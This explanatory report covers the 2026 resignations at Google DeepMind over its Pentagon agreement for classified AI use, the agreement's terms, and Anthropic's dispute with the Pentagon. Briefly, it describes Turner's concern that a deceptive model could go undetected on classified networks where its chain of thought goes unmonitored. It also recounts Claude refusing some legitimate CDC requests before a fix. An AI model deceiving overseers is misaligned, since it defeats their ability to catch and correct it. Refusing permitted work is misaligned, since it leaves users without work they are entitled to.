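# The 2026 resignations at Google DeepMind over Pentagon AI contracts

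## Google DeepMind, the Pentagon agreements and the resignations in outline

In 2026 several employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, resigned in protest at agreements that let the Pentagon use Google's AI models on classified computer networks. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The resignations drew most attention in October, when the research engineer Sofia Liguori and the research scientist Andreas Kirsch left and the BBC reported that colleagues had also left or were about to. Those who left objected to weak oversight of military use and to Google having no veto over it. Staff also said they feared that speaking up would damage their careers.

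### The laboratory and its models

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010 as an independent company and has belonged to Google since 2014. Its headquarters are still in London, and Computer Weekly reports that it has about a dozen other offices across North America and Europe. Outside the AI field, it is probably best known for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for that work.

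According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He is a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive. Hassabis was still in charge when Google signed with the Pentagon in April, but Kavukcuoglu had taken over by the time Liguori and Kirsch left in October.

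Gemini is Google DeepMind's family of AI models. Users give it requests in ordinary language, with documents, pictures or recordings attached if needed, and it produces text, computer code or images. It can also work through longer tasks in steps, using other software. The public mainly uses it through an assistant app, which had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Google also sells businesses and governments access to Gemini through its cloud computing division.

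Such a model has no fixed purpose, unlike software written to steer a missile, which is recognisably a weapon component. A model that summarises a long contract for a lawyer can summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence officer with little or no change. This is why the dispute is mostly about contract terms rather than any particular product, and why researchers with civilian projects came to think of themselves as involved. The laboratory makes the models, but Google decides who may buy them and on what conditions.

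### Classified networks

A classified network is a government computer network for secret information, cut off from the public internet and from the supplier's systems. Ordinary customers send requests over the internet to a model in Google's data centres. A customer on a classified network cannot do this, so it has to run a copy of the model on machines inside the network.

Google had the technology for classified work in place eleven months before the agreement that set off the resignations, but the terms of use still had to be settled. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level", and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, with Top Secret above it. On 28 May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), Google announced that two of its products had clearance for Level 6. One was Google Distributed Cloud,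 which runs Google's cloud software on hardware at the customer's own site, and the other was an "air-gapped" appliance, which has no connection to outside networks. Google said customers could use Gemini at both Level 6 and Top Secret.

In *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, וולמן (2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gives central priority to using AI across the armed forces. The article describes Maven, now the Pentagon's main software platform for organising intelligence and other data, as the most prominent AI system already in service. Maven grew out of the programme that in 2018 first turned Google's staff against military work.

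### Timeline

- 2014: DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google. Alex Turner, a researcher who left in 2026, later wrote in Transformer, an online publication about AI, that the laboratory had been an experiment in responsible corporate governance and that the experiment had failed.
- 2018: Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video with AI, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, finds the staff's leverage much reduced since then.
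- February 2025: Google rewrote the AI Principles and dropped the pledge, which had also covered surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
- February 2026: Anthropic, a rival AI developer, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.
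- 27 April 2026: Google signed an agreement (the April agreement) that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the same terms, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. More than 600 Google employees protested in an open letter on the day of the signing.
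- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, Google among them, for the use of AI on classified networks.
- June 2026: A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts, as Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported on the 12th.
- Summer 2026: Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, described a campaign from inside the company to prevent the April agreement.
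- October 2026: Kirsch resigned early in the month, and Liguori's last day was the 20th.
- 21 October 2026: The BBC reported that several DeepMind employees had resigned or were leaving over military use of Google's AI. The Intercept, a US investigative news site, published an interview with Liguori on the same day.
- 12 November 2026: Two trade unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that rules on union recognition, to clear the way for a ballot of DeepMind staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote that the vote was still to come.

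### How well sourced the October reports are

Liguori's resignation is the best documented. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) draws on several phone and text conversations with Liguori and on Liguori's farewell letter to colleagues. Liguori joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing power through electricity grids. The day after the April agreement became public, Liguori stopped work, using sick leave and holiday, and did not return. EconoTimes, drawing on Liguori's own announcement, also reports three years at the company and leave that began when the agreement was signed. Both accounts rely on Liguori's first-hand knowledge, and they do not conflict.

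The main source for Kirsch's departure is the BBC, which reported the resignation and published criticism of Google from Kirsch by name. An earlier public post by Kirsch supports this account. On 28 April, the day after the signing and more than five months before the October resignation, Kirsch wrote of feeling "incredibly ashamed" to be a senior research scientist at the laboratory. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reproduces the post. Liguori remained an employee for almost six months after ceasing to work. A count of departures made in May would therefore have included neither Kirsch nor Liguori.

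There is less evidence about departures beyond these two. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but EconoTimes notes that it gave no total. וולמן, who also summarised the BBC's report, wrote only that "several" employees had resigned and others were about to leave. No total is public. Steinhorn puts the London office alone at 1,200 people, so even a few dozen resignations would be a small share of the laboratory's staff. They could still matter a good deal if the people leaving were researchers whom Google would struggle to replace.

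General turnover does not fill the gap, because people left Google's AI teams for many reasons in 2026. Nolan lists several senior departures by August. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to found a company. Nolan connects none of these moves with the Pentagon. Other AI researchers resigned that autumn because they feared the technology might one day turn against humanity, a motive that Biddle expressly contrasts with Liguori's. The person who left in June was a director at Google, and Collins's headline does not place that person in DeepMind. A fair count would have to exclude anyone whose reasons are unknown, which is most of those who left.

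Liguori objected to the Pentagon agreement and also to Google's work for Israel, particularly Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract that Google shares with Amazon. Biddle writes that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and to leading weapons manufacturers there, but Google has repeatedly said that the contract is not aimed at sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Liguori had doubts before the April agreement, but stopped working because of it.

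Present and former employees told the BBC that they worried about how much human control the Pentagon would apply at critical moments, and about whether anyone could check that it was doing so. They also said that current models were not safe enough for military use. Most of them are unnamed in accounts of the BBC's report, but Kirsch went on the record, calling Google's governance neither meaningful nor sufficient for military and classified settings. These people know the models well, so their judgement of the models' reliability deserves weight, but they have no obvious way of knowing what the Pentagon does inside its own networks. The EconoTimes account contains no example of Gemini being misused in an operation, but the complaint does not depend on one, since it is about whether the safeguards are adequate.

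The technology news site The Information broke the story of the April agreement, reporting that it allows the use of Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. The BBC reported that the agreement also limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, by requiring appropriate human oversight and control. The two reports can both be accurate, but legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* think the limits are not binding, because the agreement gives Google no right to veto the government's operational decisions. The Pentagon confirmed that an agreement exists when it named Google in its announcement of 1 May.

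Employees reportedly fear that speaking out would breach their contracts and damage their careers, and the evidence for the contractual fear is stronger. According to וולמן, the BBC found that many employees were afraid to voice concerns because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. Liguori has since made the employment agreement public, and Steinhorn describes its non-disparagement clause, which forbids employees to criticise the company, as lasting for life. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration with such restrictions among the London staff in early November. By December, according to Steinhorn, the company was looking to amend the clauses, including for people who had already signed them. The fear of career damage is harder to test because most of the people who report it withhold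 their names. Their anonymity is what one would expect if the fear is real, but it prevents outsiders from checking their stories. Reports of this fear also do not establish whether Google has punished anyone.

Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. In April its spokeswoman Jenn Crider had told The New York Times that the company was proud to supply AI to support national security. She said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

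## Who resigned and the reasons each gave

At least four people left Google in 2026 and said publicly, under their own names, that its military contracts were a reason. Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori worked at Google DeepMind, and René Mayrhofer worked on Android. All four opposed the April agreement, but a stricter contract would probably have satisfied only some of them.

### René Mayrhofer

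Mayrhofer, a professor of computer security, joined Google in 2017 as director of Android Platform Security, the team that protects billions of phones. According to Telecom Live's *Google's Android security head resigns*, he had moved from that post to a principal engineer role before he resigned. His Google Research profile, *Rene Mayrhofer*, lists an advisory role with the Android team and an academic post at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria.

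Mayrhofer dated his farewell note 18 May and circulated it inside the company. Business Insider obtained it and reported it first. He also posted the note on his blog, in a version last updated on 7 June, and wrote there that it had spread much further than he expected.

In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, Mayrhofer (2026) described how Google had changed since he joined. He wrote that in his early years there, the founders still answered difficult questions from staff every week, and the company dropped Pentagon work after employees objected. He had signed the 2018 open letter himself. He also quoted the weapons and surveillance pledges in the original AI Principles, which he said had helped make Google attractive to people in his field.

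He wrote that management had quietly given up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI models use so much energy. He also objected that it was signing deals with the Pentagon for "any lawful purpose", a phrase he said the current US government had repeatedly used for acts that broke international law. He added that top management had made these decisions without debating them with staff or even telling them.

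eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports that Mayrhofer agreed to work out his notice until 31 August and hand over his projects, but would immediately stop any work on AI systems that the Pentagon agreement might cover. He said he had never really worked on the cloud side of the business, which sells access to Gemini. He objected mainly to what other parts of Google were doing.

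### Alex Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner was a research scientist working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He says in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left on 9 June 2026. He published a much longer account on his website on 15 July.

In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner then learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in that department, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and began his campaign by trying to end those sales. He widened the campaign in February, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept every lawful use of their models.

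Turner guessed that losing a hundred ordinary engineers would not sway Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but that losing a handful of star researchers might, because Google could not easily replace them. He also thought the company could easily break up a large group by offering its senior members bonuses to stay. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had publicly condemned Pretti's killing.

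On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. In his email to them, Turner said he had no objection to Google working with lawful administrations of either party, but urged the company to stop supplying ICE, directly or through intermediaries. None of the three replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with him some weeks later.

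On 26 February, with the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic about to expire, Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel calling on the industry to stand by Anthropic. The message drew more than 125 heart reactions. He noted who had reacted and approached them privately about a petition to Dean. The petition gathered about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division within a day or two, and asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines". Many of the signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere in the world, but the petition left this out of its request to improve the chances of success, a concession Turner later regretted.

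Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris on 25 February, he asked Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher who has long opposed autonomous weapons, to speak up for Anthropic. Russell told the audience that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was behind the conference, would probably poll its members on a statement. According to Turner, neither the poll nor a statement followed. The association's interim director gave him several reasons, including a lack of time for drafting and uncertainty about which principle to cite. Turner had worked in Russell's laboratory for years, and his disappointment shows in this part of the essay.

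Anthropic had sued over its "supply chain risk" label, and a nonprofit called Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court their views on a case. Turner then signed the brief, recruited eight of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind, and asked Dean to join them. Dean, one of Google's most senior figures, signed on or about 9 March, publicly siding with a competitor. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name. Google did not file one, but Microsoft did.

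The brief may have slowed the negotiations. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March in which a former official said the Google signatures had added to Pentagon worries about the company. Some officials feared that Google would back out of military work again, as it had in 2018. This is the best independent evidence that the campaign had an effect. Any such effect was brief, since Google and the Pentagon signed a deal less than six weeks later.

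Turner said that throughout March, senior managers assured him that Google's leaders would never accept an agreement covering all lawful uses. He did not believe them and circulated a memo arguing that Google would give in, citing its many government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying with the government when less was at stake.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March. He brought a 25-page draft of contract terms and oversight rules, which he had written in his holiday time. He had already sounded out several senior employees, who signalled that they would back Dean in a confrontation with Pichai. Turner proposed that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has disclosed nothing else about the conversation.

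On 1 April he sent the draft directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. When he pressed the senior staff again and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, they did not reply. He acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason he did not know about.

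Turner also signed the open letter of 27 April, although he disagreed with its demand that Google refuse all classified work. He learned of the agreement at 11.45 that night through a group on the messaging app Signal. He writes that he could not bring himself to do any more work after that. He had been thinking about leaving since February, and believes he would have stayed a few months longer if Google had not signed the agreement.

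Outsiders can check only parts of Turner's account. The New York Times reported on the petition and quoted from it, and the amicus brief is a court document. But Turner's word is the only public evidence for the managers' assurances, the promises of support from senior colleagues, the lunch, and the dealings with Hassabis and the policy staff. He published his own messages but withheld other people's replies because he would not quote private communications without permission. He tells readers that they cannot verify these descriptions and should weigh them accordingly. His conduct after leaving supports his stated motive. He did not join a competitor, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and was unemployed when he wrote the essay.

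### Jeff Dean's part and his departure

Turner believed that Dean was already committed to resigning if Google signed. In 2018, Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2026, he wrote on X that mass surveillance violates the US constitution (Field, 2026, *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup*). However, he stayed at Google when it signed in April.

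Turner infers from this that Dean never threatened to leave, because otherwise the agreement would contain at least some binding limits. The inference is weak, since Dean could have threatened to leave and still not won any limits, particularly if Pichai was more afraid of being treated as the Pentagon had just treated Anthropic than of losing Dean. Turner himself suspects that fear of the Trump administration explains much of the silence among senior people. Neither of Turner's accounts includes Dean's side.

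Dean left on 5 August, after 27 years at the company. He and three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, founded the start-up Discovery Loop, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup*. It aims to automate experiments in fields such as drug discovery and clean energy. In a news report that Turner quotes in an update to his essay, Dean said Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep the group, but that they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.

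Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called The Midas Project, told Field that the Pentagon agreement may have contributed to Dean's departure, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought it possible, but neither offered direct evidence. Turner, who had reason to want such a link, wrote that no public information supported one, though he welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge. Dean therefore does not belong on a list of people who resigned over the contracts. The August episode suggests Turner was right that Pichai would go to some trouble to keep Dean.

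### Andreas Kirsch

In April, Kirsch said he was ashamed. According to IBTimes UK, he also told Business Insider that he was "speechless" and had woken to a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared. On X, he wrote that the agreement clearly violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil".

These remarks express dismay at the decision but include little about what would have made it acceptable. Kirsch developed his position in an essay, *Trust is not Governance*, and still worked at the laboratory when Turner cited it in July. By then, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, Mayrhofer.

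Kirsch resigned in early October. Unlike Mayrhofer and Liguori, he does not seem to have published a farewell letter, so his reasons come from what he told the BBC. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a detailed summary of the BBC report for the Chinese news site Guancha, gives more of his argument than most English accounts. Kirsch said Google appeared to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was deploying it. His criticism of the company's governance also covered the safe development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

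In April Kirsch was reacting to one contract. By October he was also concerned about superintelligence, and said he did not trust how Google would oversee much more powerful systems, whoever the customer was. This broader concern is easy to miss in short reports of his departure. It is not clear from his public remarks why he left in October rather than in May.

### Sofia Liguori

Liguori, an Italian living in London, told Biddle that DeepMind had been her "dream company," where she could work alongside scientists from other fields as well as computer scientists. Her doubts started when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, which made her wonder what effect Google was having on the world and what part she played in it.

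Nimbus, Google's contract with Israel, matters to Liguori's case because it would have stayed the same even if the Pentagon had agreed in April to every safeguard Google wanted. Liguori assumes that Google's denial of any sensitive military purpose is wrong or beside the point. Her published remarks include no inside evidence of what Israel's armed forces do with the service, and because she worked on electricity grids, she would not necessarily have seen any. She says she left because she lost confidence in the company, a reason that depends less on such evidence than a formal allegation of misuse would.

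王 also told the BBC that she decided to leave because Google was working more and more closely with the US and Israeli armed forces. She said she disagreed with that direction and no longer believed the company was faithful to its professed values. She spoke despite the non-disparagement clause in her contract.

Her resignation letter, sent to colleagues under the motto "stay human", goes further than either complaint. According to the extracts Biddle published, Liguori no longer believed that the laboratory's technology would do society more good than harm. She could imagine a world in which AI helped to cut waste and decarbonise power grids, but did not think it was the present one. She called the race to deploy "agentic" AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, a net evil in current conditions. Her own project aimed to make grids more efficient, so she was rejecting the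 best argument for her own job. The April agreement determined when she stopped work, but the objections in her letter did not depend on it.

### Four different objections

The statements of those who resigned contain at least four separate objections. The first is to any contribution to offensive war, however careful the safeguards. The second is to the terms of this agreement, but not to military work in principle. The third is to a particular customer because of how it behaves. The fourth is distrust of the way companies control advanced AI, in civilian as well as military use.

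| | Offensive war in general | Terms of the April agreement | Particular customers | Governance of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayrhofer | Implied by his support for the 2018 protest | Yes | Yes, the current US government | Only in part: he objected to decisions without staff debate |
| Turner | No | Yes, his main reason | Yes, US immigration enforcement | Yes |
| Kirsch | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
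| Liguori | Yes | The trigger, but not her main argument | Yes, the US and Israeli armed forces | Yes, and she opposed the race to deploy AI |

Turner is the clearest example of someone who did not oppose all military work. His draft terms would have allowed missile defence, logistics and some intelligence analysis, and he wanted human control over each use of force. Liguori's objection was broader, and better contract language would not have resolved it. She told Biddle that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people or make it easier to escalate the brutality of war.

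It is less clear whether Mayrhofer and Kirsch objected to military work in general or only to this agreement. Mayrhofer approvingly quoted the old ban on weapons, which suggests a general objection, but he argued against the agreement because of the current US government and its idea of what is lawful. He might have accepted it under a different administration. Kirsch said that Google's oversight was not good enough for safe and responsible military use, so better oversight may be enough for him, though he has not said so.

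A binding right to inspect and refuse military uses would have met Turner's main demand and part of Kirsch's. It would not have resolved Mayrhofer's complaint about decisions made without debate, or Turner's original grievance about ICE, which concerned another department and different contracts. Liguori would probably have left even if Google had secured such a right.

### The departures over the danger of very powerful AI

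Biddle contrasts Liguori with the researchers who quit around September 2026, fearing that AI might turn against humanity. Those researchers were worried about AI escaping human control, while Liguori was worried about what people would do with AI that worked as intended. Google could therefore end its military contracts without reducing the danger the researchers feared, because a company that built no weapons could still create it.

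The distinction is less clear for the two others who left DeepMind. Turner worked on preventing AI systems from pursuing harmful aims of their own, and he argues that the agreement makes this harder. Developers can look for signs of deception in a model's "chain of thought", the rough account of its reasoning that it writes while working through a problem. Google's staff cannot read that account on a classified network, and Turner doubts that the armed forces will have people trained to do so. A deceptive model could then go unnoticed while it has access to powerful officials and infrastructure. He raises this in an appendix to his essay as a further drawback of the agreement, not as his reason for resigning. Kirsch did include future AI in his case, telling the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate for superintelligence as well as for the Pentagon.

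## What "any lawful government purpose" permits

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the April agreement, and its full details are secret, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The Information based its report of the terms on one person familiar with the matter. Reuters, whose story The Jerusalem Post carried, repeated the wording but could not verify it.

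The main points of the account are probably right. Google's statements after the signing used almost the same language about surveillance and weapons, and in a January 2026 memo the Pentagon had already ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The reported duty to adjust safety filters has no such support. Unreported clauses may also qualify the known ones.

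### The reported terms

Most software licences forbid illegal use, and suppliers usually add their own list of banned uses, as Google does for ordinary customers. Under the April agreement's general permission, the law is the only firm limit. The permission therefore covers less if Congress bans a use, and more if the government's lawyers take a wider view of its powers.

The Decoder reports that a spokesperson for Google Public Sector, the division that sells to governments, called the agreement an extension of one from November. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said the company supports logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The reported wording does not limit the Pentagon to those uses.

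In practice, the government's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a military operation is lawful, often in secret, and courts seldom review their decisions. In February, Turner gave colleagues the example of US strikes on boats off Venezuela, which had killed more than 150 people. The Pentagon insisted that the strikes were legal, while independent experts thought that some, including second strikes on shipwrecked survivors, might be war crimes. If Gemini had helped to plan them, the Pentagon would have considered that use within the agreement. Turner's draft terms would have required Google to ask for the legal memoranda behind any intended use whenever a customer demanded "all lawful use". No report suggests that Google obtained the right to ask for them.

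The agreement also names two uses that the parties regard as undesirable: domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons ("including target selection"). It states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes "without appropriate human oversight and control".

Contract lawyers normally use "shall" or "will" to create a duty. If one side breaks that duty, the other can sue for damages or perhaps end the contract. "Should" expresses a recommendation, and "is not intended for" only describes a product's purpose. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring this sentence. Google's lawyers could reply that the sentence begins with "the parties agree" and that courts try to give every clause some effect, but that case would be hard to win because the drafters chose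 a weaker phrase than "shall not". The BBC's description of the agreement as "requiring" human oversight is therefore stronger than the reported wording.

"Appropriate" has no reported definition. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that appropriate oversight need not involve a person between identifying a target and ordering fire. It is also unclear whether the phrase about oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the parties have no objection to mass surveillance inside the United States as long as officials supervise it properly.

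"Domestic" leaves out everyone outside the United States, including the DeepMind staff in London who helped build the models. It is less clear whether the word covers an American travelling abroad. "Mass" has no reported threshold, so the Pentagon could argue that a search through millions of records for a few hundred suspects is targeted.

Under another clause, Google does not have "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The clause covers only lawful decisions, so Google keeps whatever rights it has against unlawful ones. To use those rights, it would first have to learn of the unlawful decisions, which is difficult on a classified network.

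Finally, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. There are ordinary reasons to want this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Google says it gives the Pentagon access to its commercial models, so similar refusals are likely.

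The same clause could also remove protections that Google's staff care about. Bullock, quoted in Transformer, says it appears to oblige Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the Pentagon from achieving a lawful purpose. He adds that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. "Help in adjusting" is softer than "remove", so Google might have some room to refuse. But it would struggle to justify filters that block a use the agreement permits.

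### Four possible uses

An analyst could ask Gemini to condense thousands of intercepted messages from a foreign army into two pages. US law permits agencies to collect foreign intelligence and restricts what they may do with information about Americans that they collect incidentally. Those restrictions apply whether a person or a model reads the messages. The contract adds no restrictions, because the task involves neither domestic surveillance nor a weapon. The Pentagon's intelligence staff decide which messages to give the model and how to use the summary. Despite its objections, Anthropic also allowed this use.

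**Ranking strike targets.** The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. It does not forbid commanders from using computer-generated target lists. The contract's words "including target selection" appear to cover such lists, but they follow "autonomous weapons". If an officer approves each strike, the Pentagon can say that the software is a decision-support system rather than part of an autonomous weapon, or that the officer's approval is appropriate oversight. The Pentagon also decides how much time and information the officer gets. The Decoder reports that Maven, which Palantir now sells, has already been used for target selection in the conflict with Iran, with support from Claude.

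**Profiling residents from purchased data.** Data brokers sell records of people's movements, purchases and online activity, including location data from phone apps. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, generally requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a person's location history from a phone company. But the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office in 2021 that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought.

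With a model, an agency can use such purchases to assemble a file on each of a million people, more than any team of analysts would have time to study. Anthropic made this point in its negotiations with the Pentagon, arguing that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. In this case the contract adds only the "should not" sentence, and the Pentagon's lawyers decide whether the project counts as mass surveillance. Turner's draft would have forbidden converting bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already identified subjects of an investigation. Because the law is so permissive here, a binding clause would have made more difference than in the other three cases.

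**Steering a drone swarm.** According to a news report that Turner quotes, Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, submitted one of the successful entries, and then abruptly withdrew. Software in such a system turns an operator's spoken order into instructions for many aircraft. A swarm that only takes photographs raises few legal problems, but one whose drones carry explosives and choose their own targets is an autonomous weapon.

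No treaty or US statute bans autonomous weapons as a class, although the law of war governs how armed forces use them. A Pentagon directive, reissued in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. The contract's phrase "appropriate human oversight" is so similar that officials could treat following the directive as enough to satisfy the contract. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. When Google left the contest, it declined to build one product but did not change what the Pentagon may do with Gemini under the agreement.

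### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

| | Anthropic, until February 2026 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses allowed by a special government usage policy | Any lawful purpose | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | A red line, by OpenAI's account | "Should not", for domestic mass surveillance |
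| Autonomous weapons | Ban on lethal autonomous warfare | A red line, by OpenAI's account | "Should not", without "appropriate" oversight |
| Safety filters | A monitor recorded risk scores but could not block requests | OpenAI controls them | Google helps to adjust them on request |

Anthropic's red lines were narrower than its public image might suggest. Its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It protected Americans from mass surveillance but not foreigners, so a Londoner would have had no more protection from it than under Google's terms. The policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the two bans. It did have a promise that it could accuse the Pentagon of breaking, which Google apparently lacks.

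OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI said the agreement protected the same red lines as Anthropic's and left OpenAI in full control of its technical safeguards, which it calls its "Safety Stack". Such safeguards could be stronger than a contractual promise, because a filter can block a request without anyone going to court. But a filter relies mainly on a request's content, and a request to sort names and addresses looks much the same whether the purpose is disaster relief or surveillance. Some analysts also found wide loopholes in OpenAI's contract language. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

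Google's reported terms look weaker than either. Turner had called OpenAI's protections a fig leaf, and wrote that Google had merely asked people to imagine one.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two bans were in force throughout, and the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk.

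That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

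Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memo on AI strategy, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes it as one of three coordinated memos issued that day to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Turner reads the memo as giving all AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept the clause. Google signed about ten weeks before that date.

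Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security.

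Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on civilian projects.

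The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic, a "hostile" company, might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to a red line. Such a call would have concerned only the two banned uses, though having to make one during an operation would worry any commander. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

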